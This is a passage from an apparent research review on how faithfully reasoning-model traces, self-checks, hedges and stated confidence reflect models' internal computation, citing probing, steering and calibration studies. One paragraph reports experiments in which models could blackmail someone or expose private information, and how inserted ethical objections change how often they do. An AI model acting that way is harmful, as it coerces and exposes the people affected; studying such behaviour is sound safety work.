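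One of their problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how this can happen. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first pursued 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Suppose the model then decides to convert the number to decimal as a cross-check. An answer forced right after that sentence would still be 20, so the sentence would seem unimportant, even though the conversion leads to 19 if the model carries on. The calculation that produces 19 has a large effect under forced answering but may have almost none under resampling, because once the model has chosen the method it nearly always does the same calculation.

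A calculation can therefore be essential to the answer even if the trace could not have gone another way at that point. Readers will usually learn more from the plan if they want to know why a model reached one answer instead of another, and more from the calculation if they are looking for an arithmetic error.

Evidence from attention weakly supports the same conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues identified attention components that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These components focused most on plans, uncertainty management and self-checks, and very little on calculations. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, was only 0.22.

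The main results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, since no sentence can make much difference to an answer the model always gives. They also left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of continuations ended on the same answer. Many redundant checks come after that point, so the results provide little evidence about them.

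### Correct answers without the working

In some traces, the visible working can't have produced the answer. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length, which Dai and Fan call its counting capacity, and then failed abruptly.

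They then examined the available reasoning for 697 wrong answers and for 305 correct ones near or above capacity. In 434 of the wrong cases (62%), the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Of 80 correct answers above capacity, 30 had no completed count. One model with a capacity of 132 abandoned its tally of 198 items at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

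Dai and Fan conclude that the count was available to the model without the counting. In six open-weight models, they could read the count from the activations before the model answered. But for counts beyond the models' capacity, no readout gave the exact number, and over many attempts some inexact estimates will be right by chance. Some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the full trace may have contained work that the summary left out. The example still shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the visible working produced it.

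Many of the checks in these traces did not actually test the answer. In 57 of the wrong cases, the model gave an answer before counting anything, and every later check agreed with it, including checks that supposedly used a different method. Another model answered 36 when there were 37 items, and its trace mentioned "multiple checks" without showing any.

Counting identical items is an unusual task, however. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on did not change the median capacity. On a task closer to ordinary arithmetic, tracking four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased capacity in 12 of 13 models, typically by a factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan suggest that a trace can record where each object is after every swap, whereas a partial tally can't be matched to a place in a string of identical items. This explanation fits the working-memory argument.

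### How often a check finds an error

*First Try Matters* examined eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. It used another model to find every candidate answer in a trace and defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these labels.

More than 90% of reflections either confirmed a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

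These figures cover only the text after the first complete answer, and checks made during a calculation might be more useful. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar pattern with intermediate results included: about 85% to 95% of the rechecks it examined changed neither an intermediate result nor the final answer.

Checks that lead to a correction tend to help. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined steps that a model checked and explicitly corrected. The share of correct steps rose from 64% before correction to 84% after, and the models used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. The 64% suggests that most of the disputed steps were already right, so a written correction isn't good evidence of an error.

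#### What prompts the checking

If checks so rarely find anything, they may be a habit from training. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that models check more when their reasoning contradicts an early guess. To measure the guess, they had each model answer a question 64 times without reasoning. On one AIME problem, the guesses were around 20 and the answer after reasoning was 211.

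Traces with a larger gap between the model's guess and its reasoned answer were 21% to 43% longer, depending on the model and the task. Within a task, models took about equally long to reach their first answer whatever the gap, so most of the extra text came after that answer. This makes it less likely that harder questions explain both the larger gaps and the longer traces.

Dang and colleagues tested the explanation by deleting the question from the model's input as soon as the trace reached an answer. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. The result is ambiguous because deleting the question removes both the source of the guess and the facts the model would check its answer against. In a more convincing experiment, they trained a model to make particular first guesses, and wrong guesses made it check more while right ones made it check less.

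The amount of checking can therefore reflect a conflict between the model's early guess and its reasoned answer, even when the checks only repeat earlier work. A long series of checks is some evidence of such a conflict, but not evidence that the reasoned answer is wrong, since the early guesses were usually worse.

### Whether activations reveal an error

A self-check would be more trustworthy if it drew on internal information about whether the result is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such information in six reasoning models. They split traces at words like "wait", had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answer in each part, and trained a probe to predict the grade from the activation at the end of that part.

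They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most probes scored above 0.7 on questions like those in their training data, and the probe for a 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9 on AIME.

The probes could also predict the grade before the model wrote the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part and 79% at the end. But a probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

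Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have information about correctness but don't use it efficiently. Stopping each trace once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

A probe might instead be detecting features visible in the text, such as the amount of backtracking. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this by comparing a probe with a classifier that used eleven text features, including how often checks occur and where the final answer appears. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made a similar comparison using only the first step of each trace.

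| Study and model | Text used | AUROC from activations | AUROC from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subhnil and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 | whole trace | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 | whole trace | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 | first step | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would have to outperform the text features by 0.05 to count as using internal information, and their probe did not. Combining the probe with the text features worked better than the text features alone, so the activations contained a little extra information. Given a full trace, a careful reader could apparently do almost as well as the probe.

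Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap, but only one of their models was a reasoning model. For that one, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the first-step score was 0.69. The probe also failed to separate right from wrong traces of the same problem, although there were only 14 problems to compare. It may have been detecting which problems were hard.

#### Finding the faulty step

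Predicting that a trace will fail is easier than finding where it goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues let the model finish each partial trace several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In some wrong traces, the model could still succeed up to a certain step but almost never did after it. None of their individual probes located this step better than a rule based only on the trace's length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe for correctness gave 81% of these failed traces at least a 50% chance of being right at the end.

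These probes detected no reliable signal in the activations at the faulty step, though one may exist. This makes it less surprising that written checks so often miss errors.

#### Using the signal

Yuan and colleagues also tried and failed to improve answers using their signal. Steering raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and telling the model to try again lowered it by 3. Copying activations from a correct trace into a new run lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and a half-and-half blend lowered it to zero.

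They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The copying experiment is weak evidence for this, because it made the output incoherent, which would have hidden any benefit. The steering result is better evidence, but it applies only to the direction their probe found. Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction did change how often models backtracked, so some internal assessments of an answer affect whether a model keeps checking.

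### Making a model use its own check

A model can write a correct self-check and not use it. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, a later self-check was correct, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Every step in these checks had a score below 0.005. When they added the direction for using a step to the check's activations, about 51% of the answers became correct at the most effective layer.

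The check was worded the same with and without steering, so a reader couldn't have told from the text whether the model would use it. Steering made the model use the check, but the result does not show that the model reasons through it. The model might only copy a correct value from the check instead of a wrong one from the earlier steps.

Their tests on other steps suggest that the direction has a specific effect, at least when they add it. Adding it made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model follow errors it had previously ignored in 50% of MATH cases, compared with 2% for a random direction. The figures for a Llama model were 14% and 5%.

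Subtracting the direction, which should make a model ignore an altered step, gave less clear results. On AIME, it corrected 91% of a Nemotron model's wrong answers, but a random direction corrected 77%, so most of the effect could come from disturbing the altered step in any way.

On average, adding the direction nearly tripled the attention to a step. But directly increasing the attention changed only 10% of the Qwen model's answers on MATH, so attention explains only part of the effect.

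### Edited text and resampled text

Most of these interventions use text the model wouldn't have written, which can make a step look less important than it is. For example, a capable model would almost never write 1,491 after "48 × 31 =", because the product is 1,488. If inserting 1,491 doesn't change the final answer, the model may have detected the error and recalculated the product. It may still have used the correct result in the original trace.

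Macar and colleagues measured how much the source of a sentence matters in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they had the model regenerate the sentence in place and kept the versions with the intended meaning.

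Inserting handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models carried out the threat, while some kinds of regenerated sentence eliminated the behaviour. When continuing the text in the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the regenerated ones.

Part of this difference may come from the sentences' content, because a specific objection is harder to ignore than a general one. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go anywhere, while the regenerated sentences responded to the plan the model had just written.

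The results on MATH problems were mixed. The model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences in the text that followed, but 32.3% of the regenerated ones. Regenerated sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on that text (3.84 compared with 3.49, on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The objection is therefore weaker for the mathematics traces that Zhao and colleagues studied than for decisions about how to act.

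If models tend to ignore unnatural text, the measured share of decorative steps is probably too high, because steps the model does use can appear unused when their edited numbers look wrong. High scores are more trustworthy, since those edits changed the answer despite being unnatural. They support the claim that the answer depends on some calculations, but the exact shares remain uncertain.

This objection does not apply to the effect of plans measured by resampling, because the model wrote all of the text itself. Nor does it apply to the finding that most checks confirm an earlier result, because that finding comes from counting passages in unedited traces.

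### What a redundant check can still do

Checking can raise a model's average accuracy even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right in 90 traces out of 100. It checks every answer, corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, and never changes a right one. Then 96% of the checks confirm the first answer, yet removing them would lower accuracy from 94% to 90%. This 4-point gain is close to the 1.4 to 3.5 points that *First Try Matters* measured.

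In the same paper, stopping traces after a few candidate answers saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, so the later text contributed to some correct answers.

An intervention on a single trace will usually miss this benefit, because if the first answer is right, it still has plenty of other support after the check is altered. The second half of the True-Thinking Score is a better test because it measures whether a correct check can still lead to the right answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues steered, the check could not correct the answer.

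But that test is harsher than an ordinary mistake because it alters all the earlier numbers at once, whereas a real slip may affect only one line and whatever follows from it. The test also forces an immediate answer, so the model has no chance to go back over the earlier work when the check conflicts with it.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which GPT-4.1 inserts mistakes into a partial solution and the model continues from there. In the same paper, models trained specifically to verify solutions became better at verification and wrote shorter traces, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had started to check mainly when they detected a possible error. If so, a check in such a model's trace would be more informative than one in the trace of a model that checks everything.

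When a model checks every answer, a successful check is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the invented example, 90 of the 96 confirmed answers are correct, so a successful check raises the probability of a right answer only from 90% to 94%.

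## Hedges and stated confidence

Some passages in a trace describe how reliable the answer is. In the chair problem, the model might write "this is probably A, though it's close" halfway through, or reply "90%" when a user asks how sure it is. To judge such a passage, it helps to separate the model's actual chance of being right, its internal estimate of that chance, and the words or number in the text. A researcher can measure how often the model is right by running the same question many times, and may be able to read the internal estimate from the activations with a probe.

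Suppose the model solves problems like this one in 60 runs out of 100, a probe reads the model's internal estimate as 75%, and the model writes "I'm 95% sure". A user sees only that the model is overconfident by 35 points. More faithful reporting would remove at most 20 of those points, and removing the rest would require a better estimate.

A confidence score that a user requests, a hedge in an answer and a hedge in a reasoning trace arise in different ways, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

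### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence, like a probe's confidence, is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. A model that states its overall accuracy every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

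Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. X always states 70%. Y states 95% for 60 answers, 54 of them right, and 85% for the other 40, 16 of them right. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers with similar stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

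The calibration error is zero for X. For Y it is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.85| = 0.21, which is poor. AUROC, which Zhang and colleagues used for their correctness probes, measures discrimination. With ties counted as half, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.79.

Y is more useful for deciding which answers to check. Someone who knows Y's track record can read its "85%" as 40%, but X's stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

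### Numbers on request

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for answers and probabilities on questions ranging from science trivia to logic problems from law school admission tests. Stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that stated confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

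Five of the eleven were reasoning models, and they were much better calibrated than the six chat models on LifeEval. Each question gave a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probability. The reasoning models stated 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%, with an ECE of 0.037. The chat models stated 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%, with an ECE of 0.150.

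LifeEval is an unusual test, however, because the uncertainty is about the person's lifespan. A reasoning model can recall mortality rates and calculate the probability without any information about its own reliability. In the chair problem, the only uncertainty is whether the model has solved it correctly.

Calibration varies a lot among newer models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how reliable models' highest confidence ratings were when they filled gaps in proofs. The calibration error for those ratings was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, while other models were severely overconfident. The paper concludes that scale and reasoning ability alone don't produce good calibration, which probably needs specific training.

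#### Training a model to state its confidence

Wang and colleagues show why such training can fall short. They had three small open-weight models answer each mathematics problem ten times and state a confidence after each answer. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and they clustered at the top of the scale even for wrong answers.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depends on the stated confidence *c* and on whether the answer is right (*z* = 1) or wrong (*z* = 0):

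reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.09 if it states 30%. Training with this penalty lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but didn't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two benchmarks than on the easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

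Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that reinforcement learning adjusts a model only on the basis of responses it produces. The adjustment for each confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model states it. If a model states 40% once in a thousand responses, it learns very slowly when to state 40%. It can still improve its average calibration by shifting between the few high values it already uses. When they first trained the model on examples that covered the whole range of values, both calibration and discrimination improved under all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Training can therefore partly correct a narrow range of stated values.

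The meaning of a stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether its answer is right. A well-calibrated model might reasonably state 90% before the trace, but if it then makes an arithmetic slip, it should state much less at the end.

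### Where a stated number comes from

A model might form a confidence rating only when asked for one, or it might have already assessed its answer and retrieve the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer trivia questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked for one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were informative but far from perfect, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

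The experiments focus on two tokens in the prompt: the newline directly after the answer, and the colon after which the model writes its rating. The request for a rating comes after the newline, so the newline's activation can't contain information about it. If that activation contains a confidence estimate, the model computed the estimate before processing the request.

#### Changing the activations

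Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model with a direction computed by subtracting the average activation for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the average for 25 rated "Almost certain". They used only correct answers, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Adding or subtracting it at the next token had no effect.

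An activation patching experiment used 200 answers with high confidence ratings. Replacing the input for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions hid the answer from the model, and the ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the newline's original activation at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, although the answer was still hidden. Restoring the original activation of the token after the newline recovered none.

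Kumaran and colleagues used ablation to test whether the confidence ratings depend on the newline. When they replaced the newline's activation with an average over high- and low-confidence cases, the ratings changed only in part.

Kumaran and colleagues swapped the newline's activation between questions to test whether it stores confidence or only the content of the answer, from which the model works out a rating later. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings produced no comparable shift. The question receiving the activation was still in the prompt with its own answer, so the swap had transferred something specific to confidence.

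#### Tracing the route

To trace the estimate's path, they blocked attention between particular tokens in a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21%, and blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%. The model therefore seems to gather confidence from the answer's tokens, store it at the newline, and retrieve it at the colon. The layers where each intervention had the most effect fit this order.

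| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | layers 21–25 | layers 30–35 |
| Patching | layer 25 | after layer 30 |
| Ablation | layer 25 | after layer 30 |
| Swapping | layer 26 | later than at the newline |
| Attention blocking | layers 22–28 (reading the answer) | layers 30–36 (reading the newline) |

The estimate probably travels through other tokens besides the newline. With the original, longer prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the estimate could also travel through the hundred or more instruction tokens between them. But preventing every later token from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings.

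It is also less certain that the model computes the estimate while it first writes the answer. In the main experiments, the model reads an answer that the prompt introduces as its own. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the newline's activation would be identical whether the model read or wrote the answer. That requires identical preceding text, but when the model originally produced the answers, the instructions about confidence came before the question. The experiments show that the model assesses an answer it reads, before any request for a rating, which is slightly weaker than showing that it assesses every answer as it writes.

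#### More than token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues found that the simplest possible source for a rating, the probabilities with which the model chose the answer's words, explained only 10% of the variation in ratings. This figure combines six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Intervening on the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the probabilities for the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings.

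The ratings therefore depend on some other assessment of the answer, though not necessarily a better one. The average token probability had a slightly higher AUROC (0.75) than the ratings (0.71).

The stored estimate changed what the model wrote many tokens later, which is also evidence against Kim and colleagues' claim that unwritten doubt can't influence later text.

#### The test with a reasoning trace

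In all their experiments on Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to rate its confidence without any reasoning. They also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. It reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens before answering trivia questions. They then showed it its trace and answer and had it rate its confidence.

Patching gave much the same result as before. With the question, trace and answer hidden, restoring the newline's activation recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swaps also moved the ratings, mostly upwards. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the token after it. Probes suggest that, without the newline's copy, the model could still use information about the eventual rating held at other tokens. That information increased over the course of the trace, and at the trace's last token it was about as strong as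 at the newline.

This supports the idea that an assessment of the answer builds up during a trace, but the test is limited. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", and trivia questions need little reasoning. The rating also came in reply to a separate request after the trace was complete, so the experiment does not show how a model produces a line like "I'm 90% sure" in the middle of a trace.

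#### Biases in the estimate

The internal estimate can itself be systematically wrong. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. The prompt sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes hid it. Across all the kinds of advice in the prompt, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice and 13.1% when it could. It never changed its answer when it could see its first choice and received no new information.

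One experiment measured a model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, rather than by asking for a number, and found that the model became more confident in its choice when it could see that choice. A reasoning model can always see the answers it has already written in its trace, so its confidence may rise for the same reason, even if later steps add no evidence. However, the experiment used direct answers, so it did not test this within a trace.

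### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model's activations may contain more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both kinds of information in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked the model in one prompt only to solve a problem, and in another only to rate its chance of solving it. To estimate the actual chance, they had the model attempt each problem 50 times.

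In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe could predict this chance from the activation at the end of the solving prompt, before the model had written anything. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the stated confidence from activations under the rating prompt. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is a "readout failure", in which the model has the information but does not use it when stating its confidence.

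The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular directions can also make similar predictions if activations that are high along one direction tend to be high along the other. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones, but this does not rule out correlated predictions. When they computed the directions by subtracting averages, as one does for steering, the similarity under the rating prompt reached 0.26, so stated confidence was not entirely unrelated to accuracy.

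#### When the prompt also asks for a solution

With a third prompt, the model had to give a rating and a solution together. The similarity between the two averaged directions then fell to −0.63 at one layer, so the direction for higher stated confidence pointed away from the direction for accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that signs of effort raise the model's confidence.

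The name is misleading, because the prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The effect may come from preparing to solve a problem, but it isn't evidence that a long trace makes a confidence number stated at the end less reliable. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models that gave a confidence number with their final answer. Those numbers separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.75.

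#### What steering changes

Miao and Ungar prompted the model to express high or low confidence about the same questions, then subtracted the average low-confidence activations from the average high-confidence ones to get a steering direction. Llama's average stated confidence on MATH fell from 45% to 18% when they subtracted this direction at the highest strength they tested, and rose to 86% when they added it at the highest strength. A direction derived from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions.

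Raising or lowering the model's stated confidence on every question does not make it more accurate, so the researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a separate steering strength for each question. If the probe predicted a 30% chance of success, they steered the model until its stated confidence was close to 30%.

| Model | ECE on MATH without steering | ECE with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
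| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

The improvement is large, but much of it follows from the design, in which the probe supplies the estimate and steering makes the model state it. The result shows that the activations contain a usable estimate and that researchers can control the stated number, but not that the model would report that estimate without steering. Steering also avoided harming the model's solutions only because the model rated its confidence in a separate run. When it gave a rating and a solution together, stronger steering made its solutions less accurate.

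Training may be able to connect a model's stated confidence to its internal estimate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence after it finished reasoning, and reports that most of its remaining errors came with low confidence. The main changes were in the late layers, which fits the idea that training taught the model to use an estimate it already had. Rewarding calibration doesn't always achieve this, as Wang and colleagues' less successful training shows.

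### Hedges in answers

Users rarely ask for a percentage and are more likely to notice words such as "probably" or "I think", which a model may add or leave out unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied these hedges in five open-weight models, using 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and a version without a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?"

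The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so a hedge has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 as evidence of an error. The absence of a hedge has a ratio of 0.85, so it is almost no evidence that an answer is right. The AUROC was only 0.56.

The questions with a missing detail are a stronger test, because the model has to guess who or what the question is about. It asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. When it answered, it was wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the clear versions. But wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often (27.3% compared with 22.3%), and the difference was not statistically significant. In these cases, the wording gave readers little indication that the model was guessing.

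Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also switched reasoning off or used its lowest setting, so the results provide little evidence about answers that follow a long trace.

#### Whether "probably" means the same thing twice

A model might use hedges in its own way but still consistently. If "perhaps" always went with a confidence of about 80%, a reader could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they generated several more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it:

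confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all additional answers)

If 3 out of 10 additional answers contradict "It is probably Apache", the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The average over every sentence with "probably" is the confidence associated with that word for that model and dataset.

Within a dataset, these averages predicted the confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying the averages from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. For many models, a given word, such as "probably", went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

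Different hedges also went with very similar levels of confidence. For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across datasets only when Liu and Cohan included sentences without a hedge as a separate category. When they left those sentences out, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for one small Qwen model. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

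The prompt told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, so these hedges were not entirely spontaneous. The confidence measure also comes from comparing answers, not from activations, and a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. Liu and Cohan did not cover complex reasoning, and they note that uncertainty in a model's working may take forms that individual hedging words don't capture.

### Hedges in traces

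Hedges in a trace should have more to reveal, because a model that is working through a problem has more occasions to express doubt. Pandey and colleagues counted them in 5,455 traces from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They compiled a separate list of hedging words for each model, since models differ in how they express doubt, and a second list of words for checking, such as "verify". Their score is

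hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking words + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checking words scores 2, and a trace without hedges scores 0. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model follows it with a check, although counting words can't show whether the check addressed the same doubt.

A quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to right answers. Overall accuracy was about 80%, judging from the improvement they report for their filter, so traces with at least one hedge must have been right about 75% of the time. On these figures, the absence of hedges has a likelihood ratio of about 6 as evidence that an answer is right, while the presence of a hedge has a ratio of only about 1.4 as evidence that the answer is wrong. Sadi and colleagues found the reverse for hedges in answers, where the absence of a hedge was very weak evidence. A model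 has many more opportunities to hedge in a trace than in an answer, so a trace with no hedges is more unusual.

Pandey and colleagues attribute 46 of the 54 errors in hedge-free traces to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, and so put the true accuracy of these traces at 99.4%. But they reviewed only the answers marked wrong, so the correction could only raise the figure. The share of traces without hedges was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 4% for a small Qwen model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced just seven such traces, three of which ended in answers marked wrong.

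#### Compared with other signals

Three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, provide only a summary of their reasoning, so the full traces are better evidence of what models write.

| Signal (average AUROC) | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Trace length | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.80 | 0.78 |
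| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.76 | 0.72 |

On full traces, the ratio did better than length, so it reflects more than how much the model wrote. Combining the hedges with the number did better than using either alone, which suggests that they contain partly different information. But the comparison pools questions of different difficulty, so a hedge, like a "Wait", may indicate only that the question is hard. A monitor can still use the ratio to choose which answers to check, but the result doesn't show that hedges distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

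Studies of other tasks give mixed results. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models categorised classroom talk and explained their reasoning, and words like "might" and "could" were more common when the category was wrong. *CoRA* (2026) tried to predict correctness from surface features of the traces' language. On medical and science questions, many AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.60. The features were more informative on mathematics questions, where the AUROC for a Qwen2.5 model was 0.59 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.74 after *CoRA*'s training, which aims to align a model's confidence with its written reasoning. Retraining a model may therefore change how useful its hedges are as evidence.

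#### Hedges and the state of the model

All of these studies compare hedges with the correctness of the final answer. There is much less evidence on whether a hedge reflects doubt at the point where it appears. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports one of the closest tests, in which hedging words remained common after the model's answer had settled. The probability of the forced answer stayed high for the rest of the trace, so these later hedges did not coincide with renewed indecision about the answer.

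Hedges might still reflect doubt about whether the answer is right. A model can be certain to give an answer that it would rate as only 60% likely to be correct, because it has no better candidate. The probability of a forced answer can't reveal this doubt because it measures the model's commitment to the answer. Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction is more relevant, since steering along it changed both the model's confidence ratings and how often it backtracked. However, they tested words such as "Wait" directly after an answer, not hedges in general.

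A hedge, like a backtrack, may also be about something other than the final answer, such as whether delivery is charged per order or per chair. In that case, a probe for the final answer might show no change.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty throughout a trace from the model's state instead of its wording, which provides a possible standard for checking hedges. The resulting uncertainty profile strongly predicts correctness on mathematics and logic problems. For Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics, average uncertainty fell over both right and wrong traces, but the two averages diverged in some parts. If hedges track this uncertainty, they should be more common where it is high, even among traces of the same question.

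## Reasons given and evidence cited

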